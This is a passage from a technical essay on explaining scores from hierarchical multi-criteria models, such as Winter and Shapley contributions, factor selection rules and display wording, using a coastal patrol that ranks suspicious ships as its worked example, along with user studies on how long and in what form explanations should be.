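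Speed matters less when nobody is waiting for the result. Labreuche (2025), in *Winter values and Banzhaf indices for interpretability*, applies the method to a system that tracks aircraft. The system's quality score covers position errors, heading errors and completeness, separately for commercial and recreational aircraft. A supervisor asks why the score has fallen over the past 12 hours, and an answer that takes a minute to calculate would still be useful.

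### When a criterion feeds two branches

All of this assumes that each criterion appears in only one place. Suppose the commander decides that high speed is suspicious in itself, and the modeller connects current speed to the suspicion node as well as to kinematics. The diagram is then no longer a tree, and the rule about allowed orders stops working properly.

In the simplest case, one branch contains criteria a and x, and another contains x and b. The only orders that keep each branch's criteria together are a, x, b and b, x, a. The shared criterion x therefore always changes second, and the calculation leaves out its effect when it changes first or last. If a third branch contains x and c, no order works, because x can't be next to three other criteria in a line.

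*Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions on weighted directed acyclic multigraphs* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) extends the Shapley value to networks of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each starting point is a single player, and each later point is a group with its own value. The method first finds what each group adds beyond everything that leads to it. It then divides that amount among the players in proportion to the number of paths from each player to the group. If two of the three paths to a group start from the same player, that player gets two thirds of what the group adds. Forré and Jansma prove that this is the only rule that meets three conditions, one of which is that removing a group that adds nothing leaves every share the same.

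But a designer can't feed the patrol diagram into this method unchanged. For the unsuspected ship, the mismatch alone adds 1/3 and the complete set of criteria adds another 1/3. Each of the six criteria has one path to the top, so each would get 1/18 from that second 1/3, including the two smuggling suspicions, which never changed. The network has to list more groups before the method can show that those two criteria contributed nothing. If it lists every possible group, the method gives the plain Shapley value, and the commander and the governor disagree again.

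A simpler workaround is to give the shared criterion a separate copy in each branch, calculate tree-respecting contributions as usual, and add up the copies' contributions. The totals remain correct, and the commander can see how much speed counted as grounds for suspicion and how much as a means of escape. However, the calculation then includes more impossible combinations, such as a ship that is fast in one branch and slow in the other.

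### Chains of learned models

In some systems, the intermediate nodes are themselves models. For example, a bank may decide on a loan using a credit score that another company calculated with its own model. Neither company wants to share its model, so nobody can run the whole chain on thousands of altered inputs.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose G-DeepSHAP, a method in which each owner explains only its own model. The bank first divides the difference in its loan score among its inputs, including the credit score. It then divides the credit score's contribution by the change in the credit score to get a rate. The credit company multiplies the contributions from its own model by that rate to get each original input's share of the bank's decision, such as the share due to missed payments.

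For the unsuspected ship, the method agrees with the tree-respecting contribution. Capability to escape contributes 1/6 and changes by 1, so the rate is 1/6. Proximity to shore accounts for half of the change in v9, so it contributes half of 1/6, or 1/12, as before.

The two methods give different results when changes inside a node cancel out. Suppose two ships both have an identity mismatch and no smuggling suspicion. One is near the shore but slow, while the other is fast but far out. Both have a capability to escape of 0.8 and a score of 0.6. With the fast ship as the reference, the tree-respecting method gives +1/6 to the position and −1/6 to the speeds, so the commander can see that the scores are equal for opposite reasons. In G-DeepSHAP, calculating the rate would require dividing by the change in the node, which is zero, so the method sets the rate to zero. Position and speed then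 both get 0, as if the ships were identical.

The result is also unstable around that point. If the two capabilities differed by a tiny amount, the rate would be 1/3 and the position would again get about +1/6. G-DeepSHAP averages over many comparison cases, so an exact tie with one of them has little effect, but a comparison between two particular ships involves no averaging.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives biased estimates of the true Shapley values, which they accept in return for speed. They report that it is about ten times faster than methods that treat the whole chain as a black box, with explanations of similar quality. The method suits a chain with several owners, where the alternatives don't work at all. A modeller who owns the whole tree, as the patrol does, has no reason to accept the bias.

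They also offer a way to report overlapping groups, which they use for sets of genes in models of Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer. If a gene belongs to two sets, adding up the contributions in each set counts that gene twice, so their rule scales the results to remove the excess. This keeps the total right, but a set's figure is no longer the sum of its members' contributions.

### Does redrawing the tree change the reasons?

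Tree-respecting contributions don't depend on which nodes the reader opens, but they do depend on where the modeller put the nodes, so a critic could say the method has only replaced one dependence with another. Suppose an alarm requires three conditions and its score is the minimum of their three values. If all three go from 0 to 1, each gets a third of the credit in a flat model. If the modeller groups the second and third under a heading, the first gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each, although every score stays the same. A modeller could therefore make the first condition look more important by grouping the other two.

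Forré and Jansma make a similar objection to an earlier rule for networks. In their example, each of three players is worth 1 alone and pairing adds nothing, but all three together are worth 7. The players are interchangeable, and an equal split gives each 7/3. If the diagram groups the first two, the earlier rule gives them 5/3 each and the third player 11/3, while the tree-respecting contribution gives 2, 2 and 3. Forré and Jansma argue that a group that adds nothing shouldn't affect anyone's share, and in a case like this they are surely right.

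In *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, two hierarchical Choquet models that always give the same score must have the same tree and the same weights. Where the theorem applies, a modeller can't redraw the tree without changing some scores, so the tree is part of how the model represents the commander's preferences. Bresson and colleagues note that this isn't true of networks in which one Choquet integral can feed several others, which is another reason to avoid sharing criteria between branches.

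The theorem can't cover the alarm above, because a minimum of three values and a minimum of minimums are both Choquet models and always give the same score. It also covers only trees in which every node is a Choquet integral, while Labreuche and Fossier's method accepts any formula. A modeller could delete the capability node from the patrol model and write its formula directly into the top node, with position and kinematics as inputs. No ship's score would change, but the mismatch's share for the unsuspected ship would rise from 1/2 to 8/15. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the new top node is no longer a Choquet integral.

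The plain Shapley value also depends on the modeller's choices, because it changes with how finely the modeller divides the criteria. Fulop gives an example with three inputs, where the model needs the third input and at least one of the other two, which are interchangeable. The plain Shapley value gives 2/3 to the third input and 1/3 to the interchangeable pair together. With a single input in place of the pair, each side would get 1/2. So adding a duplicate sensor can make an unrelated factor look more important. The tree-respecting contribution, with the pair under one node, gives 1/2 to each side with or without the duplicate.

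Of the two, it is better to depend on the tree if the operator recognises it. The patrol's tree follows the commander's own grouping, so the commander thinks of "capability to escape" as a single consideration, however many sensors lie behind it. This reason doesn't apply to a tree that a clustering algorithm produced or that a developer drew to tidy up a screen, and headings that exist only on the display shouldn't restrict the orders in the calculation.

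Before relying on a tree, a designer can measure how much it matters by recalculating the contributions for some typical cases with a few trees that the operators would find equally reasonable, and with no tree. In Fulop's experiments, Winter values stayed close to plain Shapley values, so the differences may often be too small to notice. For the unsuspected ship, the mismatch contributes 1/2 or 8/15, depending on the method, and is the main reason either way. For ships A and B, the contributions of the mismatch and the capability to escape are equal under one method and 0.034 apart under the other. The system shouldn't call either one the main reason, because their order depends on how the factors are grouped.

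## Choosing how many factors to show, and at which level

The patrol tree gives nine contributions for each comparison, one for each of the six criteria and one for each of the three nodes below the top. The commander in the earlier time budget has eight seconds for an explanation, which is enough to read two or three contributions. The designer therefore needs a rule for choosing which ones to show, and has to decide whether to choose among nodes, such as "capability to escape", or among the criteria under them.

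### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to show the largest few contributions, whatever their sign. Another is to show every contribution above a fixed threshold. *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) proposes showing a "minimal dominating set", which is the smallest set of favourable factors that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones.

Ships A and B from the previous section are a hard test for all three rules. Ship A's lead of 1/3 is the sum of +1/3 for its identity mismatch, +1/3 for its capability to escape and −1/3 for the suspicion that ship B is smuggling.

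| Rule | What the commander sees | Total shown |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one | Any of the three, since they tie | +1/3 or −1/3 |
| Largest two | Any two of the three | +2/3 or 0 |
| Everything above 0.3 | All three | +1/3 |
| Everything above 0.35 | Nothing | 0 |
| Minimal dominating set | Mismatch and capability to escape | +2/3 |

Showing only the few largest factors works badly here, because the explanation depends on how the software sorts factors of equal size. In the worst case, the commander reads that the main factor behind ship A's lead is the smuggling suspicion, which in fact reduces that lead. The rule does keep every explanation the same length, so each one fits the time budget.

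With a threshold, the display can show anywhere from zero to all nine contributions. Factors also flicker on and off the screen when their contributions keep crossing the threshold.

The minimal dominating set contains the two factors that put ship A ahead. But a commander who sees only those two might think ship A leads by 2/3, or might not realise that ship B is the suspected smuggler. So the explanation should also name the factor those two outweigh, which here means showing all three.

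### How a minimal dominating set works

In Erwig and Kumar's first example, a BMW scores 0.95 and a Honda 0.89. Compared with the Honda, the BMW loses 0.01 on price and 0.03 on fuel efficiency, but gains 0.07 on safety and 0.03 on comfort. Safety alone outweighs the total loss of 0.04, so the explanation can leave out comfort.

A system can find the set in three steps:

1. Add up the unfavourable contributions, ignoring the minus signs. Erwig and Kumar call this total the barrier.
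2. Sort the favourable contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Take them in that order until their total is greater than the barrier.

For ship A, the barrier is 1/3. The first favourable factor, the mismatch, only equals the barrier, so the set needs both favourable factors. Software could get this tie wrong, because a computer rounds 1/3 and may store one copy as slightly larger than another. The mismatch alone could then appear to exceed the barrier. Requiring the total to exceed the barrier by a small margin, such as 0.01, prevents this.

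Sorting first also avoids a problem with the formal definition, which allows any set that clears the barrier but would not if it lost any member. Suppose the favourable contributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 and the barrier is 0.4. The two smaller factors together meet that definition, even though the largest is enough by itself.

### Close decisions need long explanations

Erwig and Kumar extend the method to the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common way of scoring options by multiplying weights down a tree. They treat each path from the root to a leaf as a separate factor, then apply the same rule to the list of factors.

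One example is the choice of material for rural bridges in Wisconsin. The state transport department, private consultants and county highway officials each weighted six criteria, which gives 18 factors. The department's opinion has a weight of 0.4, and the department gives maintenance a weight of 0.17. Reinforced concrete scores 0.27 on maintenance and prestressed concrete scores 0.42, so this factor contributes 0.4 × 0.17 × (0.27 − 0.42) = −0.0102 to reinforced concrete's lead.

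Reinforced concrete wins by 0.3204 to 0.3194, and the minimal dominating set for this tiny lead has 12 factors. To shorten the explanation, Erwig and Kumar add up the factors by criterion or by group of people:

| Breakdown | Against reinforced concrete | Minimal dominating set |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 factors | Maintenance, in all three groups' opinions | 12 factors |
| By criterion | Maintenance | The other five criteria |
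| By group | Consultants and county officials | The transport department |

Choosing a level shortened this explanation far more than choosing factors did. The breakdown at one level shows which properties of the material decided the result, while the breakdown at the other shows whose opinion did.

Erwig and Kumar also tested the rule on 20,000 random problems for each of several scenarios. On average, it removed about 55–60% of the factors even when the two best options were within 1% of each other, and more when the gap was wider. They acknowledge that the method therefore helps least when the options are close, which is when people may most need help.

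The saving is also smaller than it appears, because their measure doesn't count the unfavourable factors as part of the explanation. In a close decision, about half the factors are likely to be unfavourable, so cutting 55–60% of the list would remove those and only a few favourable ones. The test used no human readers, so it shows how long the explanations are but not whether they help.

### When nothing counts against the ship

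A commander who has just received an alert would want an explanation even when one option is better in every respect, a case in which Erwig and Kumar consider an explanation unnecessary. When the unsuspected ship's score rises from 0 to 2/3, the mismatch contributes 1/2 and the capability to escape contributes 1/6. No factor lowers the score, so the barrier is 0 and either factor is a minimal dominating set by itself.

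Naming only the capability to escape would be wrong, because a ship that is hard to intercept but has no identity mismatch scores 0. In a weighted sum, a dominating set avoids this problem because it guarantees that the item would stay ahead even if it lost all its other advantages. There is no such guarantee when criteria interact, because each contribution is then an average. The system can check a proposed explanation by resetting the omitted factors to their reference values and recalculating the score. With only the mismatch, the ship still scores 1/3, so "mainly the identity mismatch" passes the check.

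When every contribution has the same sign, it makes sense to show the largest ones until they cover most of the difference, say 70%. The mismatch accounts for 75% of the unsuspected ship's rise, so one factor is enough. If ten factors contributed equally, the list would have seven. That is too many for an operator with eight seconds, but the designer would learn from it that the score has no main reason.

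Sometimes an explanation should mention a factor that did not matter. Labreuche and Fossier's model sentence for the commander names the mismatch as the cause and adds that increasing speed was not the reason. A rule that selects factors by the size of their contribution would leave speed out. But a commander who has just watched the ship accelerate will probably blame its speed, so ruling it out is worth a few words.

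### Nodes or criteria?

A list of criteria can leave out a factor that a list of nodes would show, even when both use the same contributions. For ship A's lead, the two largest contributions among the criteria are +1/3 for the mismatch and −1/3 for human smuggling. These cancel out, so listing only these two doesn't explain why ship A is ahead. The capability to escape also contributes 1/3, but it doesn't appear because its contribution is split into 1/6 for position and 1/12 for each speed.

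Choosing among criteria therefore favours factors that the modeller didn't divide. If the patrol added two more speed sensors, each sensor would get a smaller share and speed would become even less likely to appear in the list. Choosing among nodes avoids this problem. Nodes are also fewer and match the way the commander thinks about ships.

A big advantage of criteria is that people can check them. The commander can compare "close to shore" with the radar picture in a second or two, but no instrument measures "capability to escape". An explanation that names only nodes might make sense but give the commander no way to spot a bad input.

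The best compromise is usually to select factors at the node level and name the strongest criterion under each as evidence. For ship A, the commander would see the capability to escape as a reason, with the ship's position near the shore beside it. The display shouldn't list a node and its criteria as separate reasons, because the reader would count the same contribution twice.

### One tree at two depths

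The provincial governor's smaller tree closes the capability to escape but still shows the two kinds of smuggling. For ship A's lead over ship B, the governor and the commander would see:

| Factor | Governor | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mismatch | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Suspicion of human smuggling | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Capability to escape | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| – Proximity to shore | Hidden | +1/6 |
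| – Kinematics | Hidden | +1/6 |

The level of detail should depend more on what each person can check or decide than on their rank. The governor has no radar screen and can't do much with a speed reading, but can ask whether the grounds for suspicion are strong enough. The crew member who maintains the radar may need more detail than the commander, including the two separate speeds.

Tree-respecting contributions guarantee that the numbers agree at both levels, but a selection rule may still pick different reasons at each. Among the governor's factors, a minimal dominating set consists of the mismatch and the capability to escape. Among the individual criteria, the mismatch and proximity to shore are enough, since 1/3 + 1/6 exceeds the barrier of 1/3. The commander would then hear nothing about speed. Erwig and Kumar point out that explanations at different levels are independent and that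 the deeper one doesn't refine the other.

The system should therefore select factors once, at a level both readers can see, and let the commander open the selected nodes. The two readers then start from the same reasons when they talk by phone.

### When a node hides a conflict

A closed node can also hide differences that matter to the decision. In the earlier example, ships C and D both have an identity mismatch and score 0.6, but C is fast and far offshore, while D is slow and near the shore.

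With ship C as the reference, the capability to escape contributes 0, but only because +1/6 for proximity to shore cancels out −1/6 for kinematics. These figures come from averaging the two allowed orders:

| Order | Proximity to shore | Kinematics |
|---|---|---|
| Position first | +0.2/3 | −0.2/3 |
| Speeds first | +0.8/3 | −0.8/3 |
| Average | +1/6 | −1/6 |

Ships C and D have equal scores for different reasons. Ship D may land within minutes, while ship C has a long way to go but could outrun a slow patrol boat. The commander might therefore send a different boat to each, or send one to wait near the beach. If the commander sees only the closed node, they would conclude that the ships are equally hard to catch for the same reasons.

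A single ship can't make exactly this change, because its maximum speed since detection never falls. If ship C slowed down and came close to shore, kinematics would drop only to 0.5 and the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.633. The capability to escape would contribute just +0.033, which combines +0.117 for position with −0.083 for speed. A system that looks only for nodes that contribute exactly 0 would therefore miss these opposing effects.

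A better test is to measure how much cancels out inside each node:

```
cancelled = ( sum of the sizes of the contributions of the criteria
              under the node − size of the node's contribution ) / 2
```

The size of a contribution is its value without the sign. For ships C and D, the cancelled amount is (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 − 0) / 2 = 1/6. For the single ship that slows down near the shore, it is 0.083. For ship A's lead over ship B, it is 0, because position and speed both count in ship A's favour.

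The system should then open a node automatically whenever the cancelled amount is at least the smallest contribution the display would show by itself. If that minimum is 0.05, the node opens in the first two cases and stays closed in the third. After opening a node, the system applies the same test to any nodes inside it.

This test has to run before the system selects factors. All three selection rules would drop a node that contributes 0, so the commander could never open it. Two ships with equal scores have no minimal dominating set, because the favourable factors don't outweigh the unfavourable ones.

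### What extra lines and new concepts cost

The most detailed measurements of explanation length come from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Online participants received a set of rules that supposedly explained a computer's recommendations of meals or medicines for aliens. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the facts would alter the answer.

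The sets had 2 to 10 lines. Some also introduced new concepts, combinations of conditions that the reader had to work out first. In some versions, Lage and colleagues named each concept, defined it once and then used the name in the rules. In others, they wrote out the conditions wherever they applied.

| Change to the explanation | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
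| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| Conditions written out instead of named | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| More repetition of the same conditions | No clear effect |

Increasing the length added around 10 seconds in total, and adding new concepts added around 20 seconds. New concepts had a clear effect for both meals and medicines, but the effect of length was weaker for meals. Neither clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed. People with a fixed deadline can't take the extra time, so they might make more mistakes.

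Lage's participants took about six seconds per new concept, which would use up most of the commander's eight seconds. But they had never seen the concepts before and had to look up each definition, which the commander doesn't need to do. The delay therefore may not count against showing nodes, even though a node such as "capability to escape interception" is also a named concept that stands for several conditions.

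The finding is more relevant to a new officer or the governor. For them, "fast and close to shore" may be quicker than the node's name, at least until they have learned it.

These times don't transfer directly to a patrol. Participants had to work through the rules, which takes longer than reading a reason. Lage and colleagues also excluded more than half of their 900 recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task. The comparison between lines and concepts is more useful than the exact times.

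The amount of detail affects trust and reliance as well as speed. Lage and colleagues cite earlier research on clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short or missing explanations avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust. Another study they cite found that complete explanations helped people understand a recommendation system accurately, which is a good reason to keep the full tree available in training.

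### Detail on demand

Many designs show a short explanation and let the operator ask for more. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for air traffic controllers in the tower at Alicante, Spain. The controllers' assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. The design draws on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think of near things in concrete detail and distant things in the abstract.

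Each level of the design has a target reading time. The last column of this table adapts the idea to the patrol:

| Reading time | Alicante tower | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Overview of expected traffic | Ranked list of ships |
| Under 10 seconds | An aircraft's place in the order and the main reason for a change | Score and main nodes |
| Under 1 minute | The data behind the change | Criteria and sensor readings |
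| 1 to 5 minutes, after the work | Log of all changes | History of scores and inputs |

Controllers can hover over an aircraft to see the main reason and click to see the data. In early sessions, they wanted to choose the level of detail themselves, because at busy times they may need only the suggested order and a brief reason. Their feedback also led the designers to remove some levels.

Attaching a time to each level is a good habit because it forces the designer to decide what a busy operator can skip. The times are only targets, though. Venditti and colleagues tested the design only in early sessions with rough prototypes, so we don't yet know whether controllers can read each level that quickly or whether the design improves their decisions.

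A more direct test suggests that letting people choose the display doesn't help much on its own. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which students picked the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, using an automated aid whose advice was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how the aid weighted three capabilities, such as fuel consumption. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each capability and how it calculated the scores. Students used each display for 50 missions and could choose between them for another 50.

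| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| How they got the fuller display | Chose before each mission | Clicked a button at any time |
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Participants who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

Overall, participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, although choosing it added no wait. Being able to choose made them no more accurate than always seeing either display. In the first experiment, it also increased their workload, perhaps because they had to decide how much to read.

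The experiments weren't an ideal test of choosing the level of detail, because the fuller display didn't improve overall accuracy even when everyone had to use it. In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of correct advice with the fuller display, up from 88%, but they were also more inclined to agree with the aid in general. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found a benefit from a fuller display in an earlier experiment with a similar task, as did Tatasciore and colleagues when they pooled their own studies. Choosing the level of detail might help more in a task where the extra detail is clearly useful.

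Even so, students in the first experiment did not ask for more detail significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% against 37%), although they did when a mission looked difficult. The tie between ships C and D doesn't look difficult, so a commander would have little reason to open the node. A designer who wants operators to see more detail when there is a hidden conflict, or when a mistake would be serious, should make the system show it automatically.

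## Choosing the form and wording

After choosing which factors to show, the designer has to decide how to present them. In the earlier example, a ship's score rose from 0 to 2/3 when it acquired an identity mismatch, sped up and came close to shore, and the commander sends a boat at 0.5. The mismatch contributes 1/2 and the capability to escape contributes 1/6. The system can multiply these figures by 100 on screen, because 67 is easier to read than 2/3.

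| Form | Example | Seconds to read | What the commander can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution bars | Identity mismatch +50, capability to escape +17 | 2 | See which factor is largest and whether any count against the ship |
| One sentence | Score up from 0 to 67 since your last look, mainly because its broadcast identity doesn't match the radar. | 5 | Act on the reason or repeat it over the radio |
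| Counterfactual | No boat needed if the identity mismatch is an error. | 3 | Decide which fact to check first |
| Past case | Like the ferry on 3 May, which had the same readings and turned out to have a broken transmitter. | 5 | Recall how a similar chase ended |
| Rule | Any ship near the shore with an identity mismatch scores at least 60. | 3 | Predict the scores of other ships |

The times assume people read four words a second and don't include time to think. Bars probably take much longer than two seconds to use. In the timing experiment described earlier, people took about four fifths as long with a bar chart as with text.

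The past case is the only form in the table that can give the commander information that isn't in the model, such as how the earlier chase ended. It doesn't explain the score, since any two ships with the same six values get the same score. A single case can also mislead. If 20 earlier ships had these readings and 3 of them had broken transmitters, "3 of 20 had broken transmitters" is shorter than the story of the ferry and gives a much fairer picture.

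A rule is most useful in training. The rule in the table holds for any ship, regardless of its speed or smuggling status, so a commander who learns it ashore can apply it to every ship on the chart without reading anything.

### How the forms compare in tests

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's advice on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each form of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

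The first form showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second gave a written reason of two or three sentences. The third gave a counterfactual, such as "this alert would have a lower priority if the source address weren't on a list of known threats", and sometimes had sliders for trying other values. The fourth was a hybrid, with a confidence bar and a written reason that participants could open.

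| | Confidence bar | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactuals led to more correct judgements than written reasons, but they took 4.5 seconds longer per alert and felt like much harder work. Participants spent 7.2 seconds inspecting each one, nearly all of the commander's eight seconds. Rajhans attributes the extra time to the amount of information and to interactions such as moving the sliders. A single fixed sentence like the one about the identity mismatch should therefore be quicker, although the commander can't experiment with it.

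The hybrid's lead over the counterfactual was not statistically significant. With only 96 judgements for each form, its lead of four percentage points is about four alerts. Rajhans, who works for a security company, also warns that the sample is small.

The last row of the table counts every change of mind after reading an explanation, whether the new judgement was better or worse. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which compares two interfaces for explaining attacks on drones, measures useful reliance on the AI separately from justified reliance on oneself. These measures are more informative because they can show when people abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice.

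Rajhans had no group without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the forms is better than no explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with 286 participants, did include such a group. It tested factor importance, probability scores, decision trees, counterfactuals, similar cases and written explanations, and also reported benefits from counterfactuals. This makes Rajhans's result for counterfactuals more believable.

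*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing. It measures performance, workload, trust, preference and situation awareness (how well people understand what is happening around them). Measuring both preference and performance is important because people may not perform best with the form they like most.

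In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants who diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and fuller explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that explanations may affect decisions directly when people have enough time to review them. A patrol could therefore use a short explanation for a ship whose facts are all known and a longer one for a ship with several unchecked criteria, if the commander has time to read it.

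### What operators ask for

Security analysts want evidence and a next step more than they want an account of the model. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. These centres usually divide analysts into three tiers, which want different things:

| Tier | Work | What analysts want from an explanation | Closest role on patrol |
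|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting new alerts | A short summary, the suspicious evidence and the next action | Commander on watch |
| 2 | Investigating incidents | An account of how several alerts are connected | Officer piecing together a smuggling route |
| 3 | Hunting for hidden threats and refining the detection rules | The model's inner workings, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time | Specialist who maintains the score |

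The interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed contribution graphs during live work, and one called them just "OK". Another wanted to see where a suspicious email had come from and then what to do about it. Contribution graphs may be a poor default for a hurried operator, even though software can produce them easily. The system still needs the contributions to determine which evidence to show.

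Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed login. A contribution method might highlight the words "invalid user" and "admin" in the log. They prefer an explanation stating that the same address has tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" isn't a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known attack campaign.

That is much more useful, but it can mix facts that produced the score with facts the model never received. An analyst who sees the known campaign in the list might think the score already includes it, when it is a separate reason to worry. A display can avoid this by putting the facts the model never received under their own label, such as "Also known".

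Analysts were also willing to accept less accurate outputs from the AI, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A convincing explanation could therefore lead operators to accept an inaccurate score.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a system that adapts explanations to the analyst's tier and the urgency of the alert. In a pilot with ten simulated alerts, the system cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes compared with basic explanations, and reduced reported workload by 18%. They don't give the number of participants or report whether the decisions were correct, so the pilot is weak evidence that the system helps.

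The researchers interviewed analysts and drew a curve in which trust rises with moderate detail and falls with too much. The curve is plausible, but it is based on the researchers' coding of what the analysts said, and it describes trust rather than whether the analysts made good decisions.

### When preferences and measurements disagree

Air traffic controllers in one experiment gave different answers depending on how the researchers asked. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. A computer suggested route changes to keep aircraft apart, and participants saw its suggestions in two displays. The plain display showed only the suggested routes and the orders to give the pilots. The other added a heat map, with green areas where an aircraft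 could safely fly and red areas where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another.

The heat map is a visual counterfactual. A controller who wonders why an aircraft shouldn't turn left can check whether the area to its left is red.

Participants wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. From this, Cartocci and colleagues calculated a workload index, which rises when one rhythm (theta) strengthens at the front of the head or another (alpha) weakens towards the back. The results were:

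| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload index from brain activity | Lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), with no clear difference between experts and students |
| Willingness to use the tool (questionnaire) | Higher with the heat map (p = 0.048) |
| Expected effect on work performance (questionnaire) | No significant difference between displays |
| Interviews | Students generally preferred the heat map, while experts ultimately favoured the plain display |

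The experts' stated preference conflicted with their brain activity. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen, hide important information and draw too much of their attention. These concerns are reasonable for a busy shift, and a short test of one display at a time might not reproduce those conditions. Each person was recorded in only one scenario per display, after a warm-up.

A lower workload reading is also ambiguous. The map may have made the suggestion easier to understand, or controllers may have examined the suggestion less carefully because the map looked convincing. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how well the controllers resolved the conflicts, especially when the computer's suggestion was poor.

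The controllers thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Both groups also liked the idea of opening the tools on demand, although a free choice of display didn't improve accuracy in the vehicle experiments in the previous section. Cartocci and colleagues describe earlier research in which controllers needed explanations most when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When the AI did what they expected, they often didn't need an explanation. A patrol system that records the commander's own judgement first could therefore open the explanation automatically when that judgement and the score differ.

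Cartocci and colleagues chose a visual explanation partly because reading text can take a controller's attention away from the traffic. The patrol could also show an identity mismatch visually. If a ship broadcasts a length of 15 metres and the radar shows 60, the display could draw both outlines at the ship's position on the chart, so that the commander would see the mismatch without having to read text.

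### A bad explanation and a better one

Suppose the commander last looked at the example ship at 14:02, when its score was 0. Nobody has checked it for smuggling. A developer who prints the model's output and adds a sentence of interpretation might produce this:

```
Priority 0.6667. Main drivers: AIS_MISM_FLG (0.5000),
ESC_CAP (0.1667). This vessel presents an elevated risk
profile and is very likely engaged in illegal activity.
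```

This explanation takes only about six seconds to read, but almost everything in it is unhelpful or wrong. It uses the programmer's variable names, and its four decimal places suggest a precision that the model doesn't have. The commander can't tell what the ship is being compared with and has no reading to check against the radar.

The last sentence is the worst part. The model's score combines grounds for suspicion with the difficulty of catching the ship, so a score of 0.67 does not mean a 67% chance of illegal activity. The sentence also obscures that nobody has looked for evidence of smuggling.

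Here is a better version, with invented readings:

```
Priority 67 (0 at 14:02)
+50  Identity mismatch: broadcast length 15 m, radar 60 m
+17  Can escape: 31 knots, 2 km offshore
     Smuggling not checked
     Without the mismatch: 0
```

This has 30 words and numbers, so it takes about seven and a half seconds and just fits the eight seconds the commander has. It also keeps the reasons separate from the counterfactual. Participants in Rajhans's study were confused when probabilities, reasons and counterfactuals ran together without labels.

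**The display should use the operator's words.** "Can escape" is a short form of the commander's own name for the node. If crews call it something else on the radio, the display should use that term. The term should stay the same everywhere, because a reader who sees "escape risk" on one screen and "interception difficulty" on another may think they are two factors.

**It helps to show the reading beside its contribution to the score.** The commander can't verify "+50", but can check the radar to see whether the ship is 60 metres long, and may catch a mistake that way. The contribution is still needed to show why the reading matters.

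**The heading should state the comparison.** The commander can see from "0 at 14:02" that the contributions explain a rise since the last look. If the comparison is with another ship, the heading has to name that ship, and negative contributions need particular care. In the earlier comparison, ship A ranks above ship B despite a contribution of −33 from smuggling suspicion. The line "−33 Smuggling suspicion" under ship A's name could make the commander think that ship A is a suspect, or that suspicion lowers a ship's priority. "−33 Ship B is suspected of smuggling, ship A isn't" is longer but hard to misread.

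**The display should mark what has not been checked.** "Not checked" and "checked, nothing found" mean very different things to the commander, but the model counts both as 0. Here, a finding of human smuggling would raise the score from 67 to 100. If the display left out the smuggling line because it contributed nothing, the commander would have no reason to ask whether anyone had checked.

An explanation should show when a reading is old. How soon a reading goes out of date depends on what it measures. A ship at 31 knots covers almost a kilometre a minute, so a ten-minute-old position is useless for an interception, but the ship's length doesn't change. The designer can set an age limit for each criterion and show the time of a reading only once it passes that limit. The line might then read "2 km offshore at 14:15". Showing the time of every reading would make the explanation longer and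 the old readings harder to notice.

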